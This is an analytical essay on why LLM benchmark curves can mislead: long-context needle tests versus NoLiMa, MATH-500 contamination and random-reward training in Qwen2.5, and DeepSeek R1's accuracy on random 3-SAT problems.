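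The benchmark has 58 pairs of needles and questions. Modarressi and colleagues placed each needle at 26 positions in five haystacks made from books, which gives 7,540 trials at each length. They tested 13 models whose makers claimed they could handle at least 128,000 tokens. The table shows five of these models. Its first column gives each model's score on texts of up to about 1,000 tokens.

| Model | Short texts | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
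|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 89.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 72.1% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6% | 63.9% | 48.2% |
| Command R+ | 90.9% | 39.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 61.7% | 29.8% |

At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half as much as they had on short texts. GPT-4.1, which had passed OpenAI's needle test, also fell, from 97% to about 80%. OpenAI's o1, which writes out a reasoning trace, still fell from 99.9% on short texts to 31% at 32,000 tokens on the ten hardest pairs.

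Modarressi and colleagues then restored the shared words by asking Llama 3.3 70B directly which character lives next to the Semper Opera House. Its accuracy stayed at about 98% even at 32,000 tokens. The model, needles and lengths were the same as before, so the flat curve depended on the wording of the question. Longer documents made it harder for the model to work out what the text implied but barely affected its ability to match words.

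They also added a sentence that contained the key word from the question but didn't answer the question. This made accuracy fall further. The extra sentence should not have affected a model that relied only on meaning.

### Did the control remove only the shared words?

Hong, Troynikov and Huber, in *Context Rot*, object that 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs also require outside knowledge, such as which city a museum is in. NoLiMa therefore removes word matching and adds a need for knowledge at the same time. Missing knowledge alone can't explain why accuracy falls on longer texts, because GPT-4o answered 99.3% of the questions correctly on short texts, so it knew the facts. Recalling a fact and searching a long text may still be harder together than separately.

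Hong and colleagues ran their own test, which relied less on outside knowledge. They wrote eight needles for each question, ranging from close to distant in wording and meaning, and tested 18 models. The models did well on short texts even with the distant needles, but their accuracy fell faster with length when the needle was less similar to the question. This supports the word-matching explanation, though the researchers work for Chroma, which sells software for finding relevant passages and so has an interest in showing that models struggle with long texts.

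They also tested whether a needle is easier to find when it stands out from the surrounding text. In Paul Graham's essays, models were better at finding sentences about research papers than sentences that fitted the essays' topics. In a haystack of research papers, the difference was minimal. Standing out may help in some texts, but it's a less reliable cue than shared words.

Part of the fall in accuracy may also occur because the model finds the sentence but fails to use it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy falls with length even when the model retrieves the relevant text perfectly. A wrong final answer alone doesn't show whether the model failed to find the sentence or failed to use it.

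### Newer models

Small open models still get much worse as documents get longer. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4%. The paper's method, which adjusts how the model represents the positions of words, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 4,000 tokens to 56.5%, but the score still fell to 29.1% at 32,000.

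Larger models do better in an October 2026 version of the test. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, used four of NoLiMa's needles, which say in different wordings that a character is vegan or lactose intolerant. A one-step question asks, for instance, who cannot eat fish-based meals. A two-step question asks who cannot eat brandade, which also requires knowing that brandade is made of fish. The texts ran from 10,000 to a million characters, and the longest exceeded 200,000 tokens. In one condition, the models gave only an answer, and in another they also had to cite the lines that supported it. These are some of the scores for answers alone:

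| Model | One step, 10,000 characters | One step, 1 million | Two steps, 10,000 characters | Two steps, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 88% | 100% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 50% | 63% | 25% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered every one-step question correctly at all 15 lengths. They cannot have done this by matching words. When Banerjee and colleagues ran BM25, a standard program that ranks passages by the words they share with a question, on the longest text, it sometimes ranked the needle as low as 307th out of 5,671 passages. Lucky guesses are also unlikely, because Gemini 3 Flash cited the right line for all of its answers and GPT-5 for nearly all of them, though its rate fell to 94% at a million characters.

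So at least two models do stay flat without shared words on easy questions, but the evidence is narrow. Each model had only 16 trials at each length, and a model that gets 16 out of 16 right could still have a true error rate of about 17%. Each model gave 240 correct answers across all lengths, but all of them concern two dietary facts and two characters' names. NoLiMa has also been public since early 2025, so newer models may have trained on its needles and questions. They could have learned to connect fish with a sentence about a vegan, though not which name to give.

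The two-step questions are more revealing. GPT-5 got all 160 right at lengths up to 500,000 characters and 75 out of 80 beyond that. This may be the start of a decline, but five errors are weak evidence. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 74% with a roughly flat curve, so length doesn't seem to cause its errors. It may sometimes fail to work out what is in the dish, since asking for a brief explanation alongside the citation raised its accuracy by about 10 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows most clearly that a flat curve can depend on the question, because it ended at 100% on one-step questions and 38% on two-step ones.

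Banerjee and colleagues also made a test in which the question shares words with the hidden facts. One fact is that a company launched a wearable called FitBand, another is that the company is based in Mumbai, and the question asks which wearable a company based in Mumbai launched. Although models have to combine two facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 98% at every length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed between 93% and 100% up to 700,000 characters, but fell to 56% at that length on the one-step questions that shared no words with the hidden fact. One test hid the facts in a list of unrelated facts and the other used a book, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

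In a further test, the text supplied the missing fact, which was sometimes false. One false fact was that black coffee is made with whole milk, which would rule it out for a lactose-intolerant character. Average answer accuracy was 76.2% with true facts and 69.2% with false ones. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model whose answers were not less accurate with false facts. This is some evidence that it can follow the text where the text conflicts with what it has learned, which is a stricter test of reading than finding a sentence.

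A flat curve on harder questions of this kind would show that a model can find a sentence by its meaning in a very long text, but not that it understands the text as a whole. Banerjee and colleagues used a much smaller program, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, to sort passages by relevance to the question. It ranked the needle first for every one-step question, even in the longest text. For two-step questions, they had to keep up to 149 passages to be sure of including the needle. A model could therefore get a flat curve on one-step questions by comparing each passage with the question separately, without connecting distant parts of the text.

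### When word matching is enough

Word matching is a legitimate skill if the task is only to retrieve a passage. A lawyer who wants the clause that mentions a particular company doesn't need the model to infer anything from it, and a model that finds the name equally well in 10 pages and 1,000 is useful. The flat curve is not an artefact if the needle test is treated as a measure of recall, as Google Cloud describes it, but it becomes one when people use it as evidence that a model understands long documents.

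The strength of this defence depends on how well users know the document's wording. Hong and colleagues point out that people searching a large collection of documents rarely give the exact words they need. Someone checking whether a contract allows early termination may need a clause that mentions neither "early" nor "termination". People who do know the exact words can usually find them with an ordinary text search.

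## Qwen2.5 on published mathematics problems: scores supported by leaked answers

A model that has already seen a problem and its solution can ignore most of the problem. The best-known example involves Qwen2.5, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024, and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5, taken from the older, public MATH dataset. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the paper for which the 500 were selected, warned that people discussed MATH's test problems on several websites and that some had probably entered the training text of the paper's own models.

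### Random rewards

Developers often improve a model's mathematics through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program gives the correct ones a reward of 1 and the others 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025) that this method raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 29.1 percentage points. When they assigned the rewards at random, the score still rose by 21.4 points.

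Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so it was unclear what the model had learned. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Meta's Llama models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition whose problems for that year were published after Qwen2.5's release.

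Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested two explanations for why training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5's scores on MATH-500. The first was that MATH-500 had leaked into the model's training text, and random rewards made it better at retrieving memorized answers. The second was that Qwen2.5 had greater mathematical ability than Llama, and even noisy training could bring that ability out. If the second were right, random rewards should also help on problems the model had never seen.

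They also found a simpler cause for part of the gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with the problems in the official chat format and 72.2% with them in plain text. Removing the format therefore helped about as much as random rewards had, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly criticise several papers on reinforcement learning, arguing that a training method should at least beat the improvement from a better prompt alone.

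### The partial-prompt test

Wu and colleagues tested for leakage by giving each model only the first part of a problem and letting it continue the text. They checked whether the continuation matched the missing part exactly, and whether it contained the correct answer to the full problem.

One problem is to find how many positive integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Wu and colleagues cut the question off after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed it, including 2²⁴, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors. The opening words give no hint of 2²⁴, so the most plausible explanation is that Qwen had seen the problem before.

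The table shows results when the models saw 60% of each problem. AMC is another American competition. LiveMathBench is a collection of newer problems, and the table uses its May 2025 version.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: rest reproduced exactly | Llama3.1-8B: rest reproduced exactly | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: correct answer | Llama3.1-8B: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 53.6% | 2.4% |
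| AMC | 42.2% | 0% | 43.4% | 1.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The gap in correct answers on MATH-500 exaggerates the difference between the models, because this version of Llama answered only 1.6% of the problems correctly even when it saw them in full. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which was further trained to follow instructions, is a fairer comparison. It correctly answered 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones. Some shortened problems are evidently still solvable, perhaps because the missing text only specifies the answer's format. But removing 40% of the text lowered this model's score by about two-thirds, compared with only about a quarter for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

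The 2024 and 2025 AIME problems make a good comparison because the competition keeps the same form. Qwen solved 13% of the 2024 problems and 17% of the 2025 problems when it saw them in full, so the newer ones were not harder for it. When shown only part of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 and none of the 30 from 2025. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 40. Qwen's 2% of correct answers on partial LiveMathBench problems is less informative, since it solved only 7% of the full ones.

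### RandomCalculation

Wu and colleagues then wrote a program to generate a new set of arithmetic problems called RandomCalculation. The program starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, then builds longer expressions by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two shorter ones. The researchers generated 1,000 problems for each number of steps from 1 to 20. Because the expressions are random and were created after Qwen2.5, the model can't have memorized their answers.

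On these fresh items, Qwen2.5 showed the usual decline in accuracy as the number of steps increased. The decline was gradual with the chat format, while without it accuracy peaked at three steps and then fell.

For the reward experiments, Wu and colleagues used the problems with 5 and 10 steps, with 700 of each for training and 300 for testing. The answer to one five-step problem is 8586.00036544592, and a model would hardly ever get every digit right. They therefore gave partial credit:

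r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct answer and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For the example above, an answer of 8586 scores over 0.999 and 8596 scores about 0.499.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and small gains on the five-step problems mostly disappeared on the ten-step ones. Performance collapsed when the researchers rewarded wrong answers. Wu and colleagues concluded that the gains from random rewards on MATH-500 came from leakage rather than greater mathematical ability.

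That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty. Competition problems require the model to find a method, whereas these expressions only require it to calculate accurately. Even without leakage, random rewards might help a model find methods but not calculate more accurately. Unpublished competition problems of similar difficulty would have been a better control.

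### The dispute over random rewards

Later work found that random rewards can also help on new problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the open model OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training, then tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. In one experiment, a version that started at 13.5% reached 80% in the best of 16 runs with random rewards, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Leaked answers can't explain any gain on these problems, because they were new. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also reports that uninformative or wrong rewards helped Llama on two kinds of task.

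In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a rule that limits how far one round of training can change the probability of a token. Suppose the limit is 20% and the model already gives a token a probability of 0.85. The upper limit is then 1.02, and since no probability can exceed 1, the rule never restricts increases in that token's probability. On average, random rewards then make likely tokens even likelier. Wu and colleagues also use this mechanism to explain the gains, but they think it amplifies memorized answers in Qwen, while Shao and colleagues think it amplifies a habit of reasoning in computer code.

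In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorized answers inside the model. They copied internal activity from a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with spurious rewards into the version without that training, and this restored many of the correct answers. Layers 18 to 20 seemed especially important, and Llama showed no comparable effect. However, Yan and colleagues classified a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes the improvement came from leakage, which is part of what they wanted to show.

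There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's training data included many of the MATH-500 problems. This is enough to cast doubt on MATH-500 as a measure of how well Qwen2.5 solves unfamiliar problems. It is still unclear how much of the gain from random rewards came from that exposure.

### Accuracy by difficulty level

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports MATH-500 accuracy by difficulty level for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before and after TTRL training. In TTRL, the model answers each test problem many times, and training treats its most common answer as correct without using the real answers.

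| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.9% | 33.0% | 36.3% | 32.5% | 22.3% |
| After TTRL | 95.0% | 88.0% | 85.0% | 69.7% | 47.0% |

Before training, the model did almost as well on the hardest problems as on the easiest. After training, its accuracy at level 5 was half its accuracy at level 1. Since TTRL supplies no answers from outside, the model could probably already solve most of the level 1 problems, and most of its mistakes on them before training probably had a cause other than difficulty. The prompt format is a likely cause, given how much it affected the larger model. The nearly flat curve can therefore be explained without leakage. It fits the last of the seven rival explanations, in which errors come from something common at every level.

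The falling curve after training doesn't rule out leakage either, since a model can remember some answers and still do worse on hard problems. On a different set of competition problems, *Omni-MATH* (2024) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 86.5% at the easiest of ten levels to 25.3% at the fifth, but only to 18.8% at the tenth. On a test with only the harder half of the levels, this model's accuracy would have looked low and nearly flat.

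### How leakage can flatten or steepen a curve

As in the coin test, leakage flattens a curve if the model only has to recall a final answer. If it has to recite a whole memorized solution, longer solutions give it more chances to make a mistake. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied the second case in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small models from scratch on ordinary text plus between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set.

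With about 100 copies, scores rose sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores dropped to about zero at every level of leakage they checked, so the models had memorized the solutions without learning to solve the problems. In heavily contaminated models that always chose the most likely next token, solution length had almost no effect on accuracy, so recall alone produced a flat curve.

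The curve changed when the models chose their tokens partly at random. In the largest model trained on 316 copies, this randomness reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. One wrong token can make the model depart from the memorized text.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe this with a formula for the probability of reciting a solution of T tokens without a mistake:

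P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − (A / (1 − α)) · (T^(1−α) − 1))

E is the uncertainty that remains at every token, while A and α describe additional uncertainty that shrinks as the model gets further into the text. In an invented example where A is 0.1, α is 2 and E is 0, the probability is about 91% for both 100 and 1,000 tokens, because the model becomes more certain as it recites. If E is 0.01 instead, the probability is 34% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000.

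These models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost no problems honestly. A larger model can remember some problems and solve others. If it has memorized a share L of the problems at one level and solves a share s of the rest, its accuracy is

L + (1 − L) · s

Suppose a model would solve 60% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones without leaked answers, and gets every leaked problem right. If half of each kind has leaked, it scores 80% and 70%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. If half of the easy problems but only a tenth of the hard ones have leaked, it scores 80% and 46%, so the gap grows to 34 points.

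Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones and fewer websites copy them. They don't measure this, and it may not apply to MATH, whose easy and hard problems were published together. A model trained on the complete file would have seen problems from every level, though websites that discuss individual problems might favour some levels.

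### DeepSeek R1 and reworded questions

Rewording a problem is another way to look for memorization. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The strongest rewording described a person or thing indirectly instead of naming it. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points on this version. DeepSeek's R1 fell only from 29.2% to 26.0%, and its score rose to 33.3% on a milder rewording.

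R1 nevertheless showed signs of having seen the questions. In a second test, the researchers hid one of the wrong answer options and asked the models to supply it. R1 produced at least half of the missing words in 76.6% of cases, more often than any other model, but never the exact text. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that R1 had memorized the content of MMLU without its wording. If so, a test that rewords the questions would not detect the leakage.

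R1's low score makes this doubtful. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so R1's score could not fall much. The other five models scored between 53% and 83%. A fault in the scoring could explain both results. If the scoring program read R1's long reasoning trace instead of its final answer, it would often fail to find the chosen option. It would also find many of the missing words somewhere in the trace, but never an exact match. R1 also scored 0% at filling in a single hidden word, which the other models did correctly at least half the time. This also looks more like a scoring fault than a distinctive kind of memory.

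Rewording can also change how hard a question is. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and its own score rose by 9 points on the milder rewordings. A fall in another model's score may therefore be partly due to less clear wording.

### What contamination tests can miss

The partial-prompt test can wrongly indicate that a model saw a problem in training when the missing text is easy to guess. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, November 2026) applied the test to seven models, using AIME problems from 2025 and 2026 as a control. Given 80% of a problem, the models reproduced the rest exactly in 8.6% of cases, and in 6.2% of cases for the 2026 problems, which were newer than every model. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess from the preceding text. Given 40% or 60% of a problem, the models never reproduced the rest exactly. This supports the main result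 of Wu and colleagues, who gave models 60% of each problem and required an exact match.

Tests that accept a near match are less reliable because a model can guess some endings. On such a test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appeared to have memorized 31.5% of MATH-500 problems with at most 8 words missing, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing. If easier problems tend to be shorter, this could make leakage look more common among them. To correct for guessing, Anand counted only the endings that models from other families failed to produce. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still reproduced 11.4%, compared with at most 1.6% for models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family.

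The test can also miss leakage, so a low score is weak evidence that a model's training data contained no leaked problems. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B further training. The original model reproduced 54.6% of the endings exactly, and the new one only 2.6%. The new model may still benefit from what the original had memorized, though Anand notes that this isn't proven. Wu and colleagues found a similar difference in Qwen3, where the 14-billion-parameter base model reproduced 43.6% and the version with further training 7.4%.

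A convincing reasoning trace does not rule out memorization either. When Qwen2.5 answered the shortened problems, it often wrote coherent reasoning and even Python code that nobody ran. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) argues that written reasoning can hide memorization, and that searches for matching text fail when the leaked version was a paraphrase. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested more technical methods and found that none could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a model had trained on.

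Fresh items avoid many of these problems, but they have to resemble the old ones. Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that sets from different periods often differ in topic and style, so a change in score may have nothing to do with memory. A better control is GSM1k, a set of school arithmetic problems written to match the older GSM8K in human success rate, number of steps and size of the answer. Fresh items can also enter training data once people publish them, and a model with web access can still find answers during the test.

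A good set of new items can show that leakage did not cause a result. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) studied MNLI, a benchmark that tests whether one sentence follows from another. Models kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance even after the researchers deleted every noun, which could suggest that they had memorised the items. The researchers then made 368 new items from texts written after 1 September 2026. All eight models handled missing nouns better when the new items imitated MNLI's style than when they lacked its usual cues. The models could not have memorised these items, so the cues were the better explanation.

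## DeepSeek R1 on logical satisfiability problems: a disputed change of strategy

Researchers can largely avoid leaked answers by generating logic problems at random. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) gave such problems to five models. Four did worse when a problem had few solutions, but DeepSeek R1's accuracy stayed level. The researchers took this as a sign that R1 had learned to search systematically. However, the problems were small, and R1 lost accuracy when they became harder in another way.

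### What makes a 3-SAT problem hard

The problems are of a type called 3-SAT. This is a very small one, with three variables:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (A or not B or C)

The task is to make each variable true or false so that every bracket, called a *clause*, has at least one true item. Making all three variables true works. Three variables have eight possible assignments, and each clause rules out one of them. The first clause, for example, rules out making all three false. The three clauses rule out different assignments, so five of the eight work. The share of assignments that work, here 62.5%, is the *satisfiability ratio*. If a formula contained all eight possible clauses on these variables, it would be unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment would work.

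The second measure is the *clause-to-variable ratio*, which is 1 in this example. In a longer formula, each clause still rules out an eighth of all assignments, though different clauses may rule out some of the same ones. With m random clauses, the average share of assignments that work is (7/8)^m. A formula with 10 variables has 1,024 possible assignments, which gives these averages:

| Clauses | Clauses per variable | Average number of assignments that work |
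|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 269 |
| 20 | 2 | 71 |
| 43 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 80 | 8 | 0.02 |

As the number of clauses per variable rises past about 4.27, the share of large random formulas that are satisfiable drops abruptly from almost all to almost none. The drop is more gradual for small formulas. Programs that solve these problems, called SAT solvers, also take longest near this ratio, and Hazra and colleagues call the range around it the hard region. When there are few clauses, most choices lead to a solution, and when there are many, contradictions turn up quickly. In between, a solver may set many variables before it detects that an early choice was wrong.

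The two measures are related, but one can change while the other stays the same. On average, 7% of assignments satisfy a formula with 20 clauses, whether it has 5 variables or 10. But the formula has 4 clauses per variable if there are 5 variables, which is close to the hard region, and only 2 if there are 10, which is well below it.

### The experiment with R1

Hazra and colleagues used about 5,000 random formulas with at most 10 variables and 110 clauses. In one version, the models saw the formula as lists of numbers. In the other, they had to choose dishes for a group of people. Jay, for instance, likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie, so he is satisfied if the order includes nachos, includes ratatouille, or leaves out pie. The models had to give a selection that satisfied everyone or report that none existed, and the researchers checked the answers with a solver.

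GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 did well in the easy regions but fell to about 10% accuracy in the hard region. R1 also lost accuracy there, but still did better on hard formulas than the other models did on easy ones.

To study the satisfiability ratio, the researchers used only satisfiable formulas and looked at the easy and hard regions separately. In both regions, the other models did better when more assignments worked, but R1's accuracy did not depend on the ratio. R1's accuracy was therefore flat on this measure of difficulty but fell on the other, clauses per variable. The two results are compatible, partly because the comparison by clauses per variable also included unsatisfiable formulas, for which a model has to rule out every assignment instead of finding one that works.

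Giving the same answer every time can't explain R1's flat curve, because a model had to supply a working assignment to score. A fixed assignment, such as ordering every dish, would succeed less often as working assignments became rarer. On random formulas, its success rate would fall from about 30% where 30% of assignments work to about 1% where 1% work.

The comparison with V3 is especially useful because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. That training, or the long reasoning traces that came with it, must account for much of the difference.

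The result also changed the researchers' minds. In *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024), an earlier study with the same design, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region and was higher when a problem had more solutions. They concluded that language models were incapable of true reasoning. A year later, they wrote that R1 showed signs of having learned the underlying reasoning, and that models like it could be a "step-change in reasoning abilities".

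When GPT-4 Turbo only had to translate the menu problem into a formula for a solver, its score stayed close to 100% at every clause-to-variable ratio because the solver did the search.

### Had R1 learned to search?

Hazra and colleagues compare R1's steady accuracy to that of a classical SAT solver. Given enough time, a complete solver always finds a working assignment if one exists, so its accuracy is 100% at every satisfiability ratio, though it may take longer when solutions are rare.

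A model could also get a nearly flat curve by guessing many times. Suppose it picks assignments at random and checks each one without error. If a share s of assignments satisfy the formula, its chance of finding one in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^k.

| Share of assignments that work | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 88% | over 99.9% |
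| 1% | 1% | 18% | 96% |
| 0.3% | 0.3% | 6% | 62% |

R1 could write up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning, enough for 320 attempts if each took 100 tokens. Its curve would then stay flat as the ratio fell from 50% to about 1%, and drop only among formulas with very few solutions. In the 2024 data, the ratio ran up to about 40% in the hard region and 62% in the easy regions, so the drop would fill only a tiny strip at one end of a graph covering that range. Making 320 attempts instead of one would therefore make a model look like a solver without changing its strategy.

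The reasoning traces are evidence against such blind guessing. On one formula with 10 variables, R1 looked for clauses with a single item and for variables that appeared in only one form (for example, always as "A" and never as "not A"). It then counted how often each variable occurred, set variables one at a time and worked out what each choice implied. When it reached a contradiction, it went back and changed an earlier choice. This resembles the tree search that solvers use. GPT-4o went through the clauses in order, setting variables as it went, and stopped at the first contradiction.

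Both models wrongly concluded that this formula was unsatisfiable. R1 treated a variable as still set after undoing that choice, and it stopped before trying every branch. In other cases it overlooked a clause, for instance by considering only 47 of 48. If the traces reflect how R1 reached its answers, it used a recognisable search but carried it out unreliably. Hazra and colleagues give examples but don't report how often each behaviour occurred, so it is hard to tell how much of R1's advantage came from backtracking.

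The early stopping is also hard to reconcile with the flat curve, because a search that covers only part of the tree should miss solutions more often when there are few of them. Perhaps R1 rarely stopped early on satisfiable formulas, or perhaps most of these formulas had enough solutions for a partial search to find one. Results broken down by number of variables and number of solutions would help settle this.

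The length of the traces is ambiguous too. R1 wrote more as the formulas got longer, while the other models' outputs stayed about the same length, which suggests that R1 adjusted its effort to the problem. But its traces remained long above the hard region, where a solver's running time falls again. Hazra and colleagues explain that R1 often tried several approaches before it concluded that no assignment worked. A careful person might do the same.

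R1 also did nearly perfectly on two easier kinds of problem: 2-SAT, where each clause has two items, and Horn-SAT, which limits how many items in a clause can lack a "not". The other models' accuracy on 2-SAT dipped near that problem's threshold of one clause per variable, but R1's did not. For both kinds of problem, computer scientists know methods whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the formula's length. Whether 3-SAT has such a method is the open question of P versus NP.

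Language models can, in principle, carry out this kind of search. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can decide 3-SAT problems by backtracking in written steps. They proved this by constructing such a transformer, which shows that one is possible but doesn't establish that R1 is one.

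On balance, there is good evidence that R1 approached these problems differently from V3, at least by working longer and revising its choices. The evidence that it had learned a general method is weaker, because problems with at most 10 variables are too small to test a method thoroughly. Hazra and colleagues point out that ordinary solvers handle thousands of variables with perfect accuracy.

### Models that call nearly every formula satisfiable

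Two studies from 2026 are relevant to the claim about R1, although neither repeats the experiment. The first, by Zhang, Chen and Chen (*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, 2026), examines whether a correct verdict of "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" shows that a model has solved the problem. They tested 12 models on more than 2,700 3-SAT formulas. In one experiment, they generated 320 formulas with 75 variables at each of five clause-to-variable ratios, from 3.5 to 5.5.

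Most of the models called nearly every formula satisfiable, even at ratios where almost none was. Their accuracy therefore mostly followed the share of satisfiable formulas, falling from close to 100% at a ratio of 3.5 to close to 0 at 5.0 and above. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o1 were the main exceptions.

As on PROLONG, the two kinds of problem are balanced, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% at every size. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored matched pairs, each consisting of an unsatisfiable formula and a version made satisfiable by a small edit, such as changing A to "not A" in one clause. The model saw the two formulas separately and scored only if it classified both correctly.

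If a model calls formulas satisfiable at random with probability p, its chance of getting both right is p × (1 − p). This is 25% for coin-flipping and lower for any other value of p. The table compares some invented models:

| Way of answering | Accuracy on single formulas | Score on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 50% | 0% |
| Coin-flipping | 50% | 25% |
| "Satisfiable" at random 90% of the time | 50% | 9% |
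| Right on every satisfiable formula and 60% of unsatisfiable ones | 80% | 60% |

Pair scores were close to 100% for the smallest formulas. With 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 was right on around 50% of single formulas, and their pair scores were often below 20%, which is worse than chance. GPT-5 scored 79% on pairs with 25 variables. It scored 35% with 50 variables, but that figure is not very reliable because about four-fifths of its runs timed out.

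This drop is relevant to R1 because Hazra and colleagues tested formulas with no more than 10 variables. One of the 12 models was "deepseek-reasoner", a name DeepSeek has used for its reasoning models. It was better than most at recognising unsatisfiable formulas, but by 25 variables its accuracy was also near 50%. If R1 is similar, its accuracy would probably not have stayed flat on much larger formulas.

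Zhang and colleagues, however, varied the number of variables, not the satisfiability ratio. Their pairs would also be a poor way to study that ratio, because they cover only the low end of the range on which R1's curve was flat. Any assignment that satisfies a formula after the one-clause edit must violate the original clause, or the original formula would have been satisfiable. A clause rules out only an eighth of assignments, so at most 12.5% can satisfy the edited formula.

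Matched pairs also test only the verdict on whether a formula is satisfiable. Asking for a working assignment, as Hazra and colleagues did, is a stricter check. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) scored both the verdict and the assignment on 2-SAT. It tested seven open models, not including R1, on 10 formulas per setting, each worded six ways. The table shows results for two of these models on a family of formulas that are all satisfiable.

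| Clauses | Llama 3.3 70B: correct verdict | Llama 3.3 70B: working assignment | GPT-OSS-120B: correct verdict | GPT-OSS-120B: working assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 98% | 13% | 100% | 83% |
| 100 | 100% | 2% | 100% | 53% |
| 200 | 98% | 0% | 73% | 23% |

The accuracy of Llama's verdicts stayed almost perfectly flat from 10 to 200 clauses, while the share of its assignments that were correct fell from about half to none. On a family of unsatisfiable formulas, Llama gave the correct verdict at most 20% of the time. Its flat accuracy therefore came mainly from a tendency to answer "satisfiable".

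GPT-OSS-120B's results are harder to interpret. Its curve for verdicts was also flat up to 100 clauses, but it found far more working assignments than Llama did. When it gave a correct verdict without a working assignment, it may have recognised that a solution existed but been unable to write it out in full, or it may have got one of the many variables wrong. Such a verdict therefore proves neither that the model guessed nor that it found a solution.

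### Hard for a solver and hard for a model

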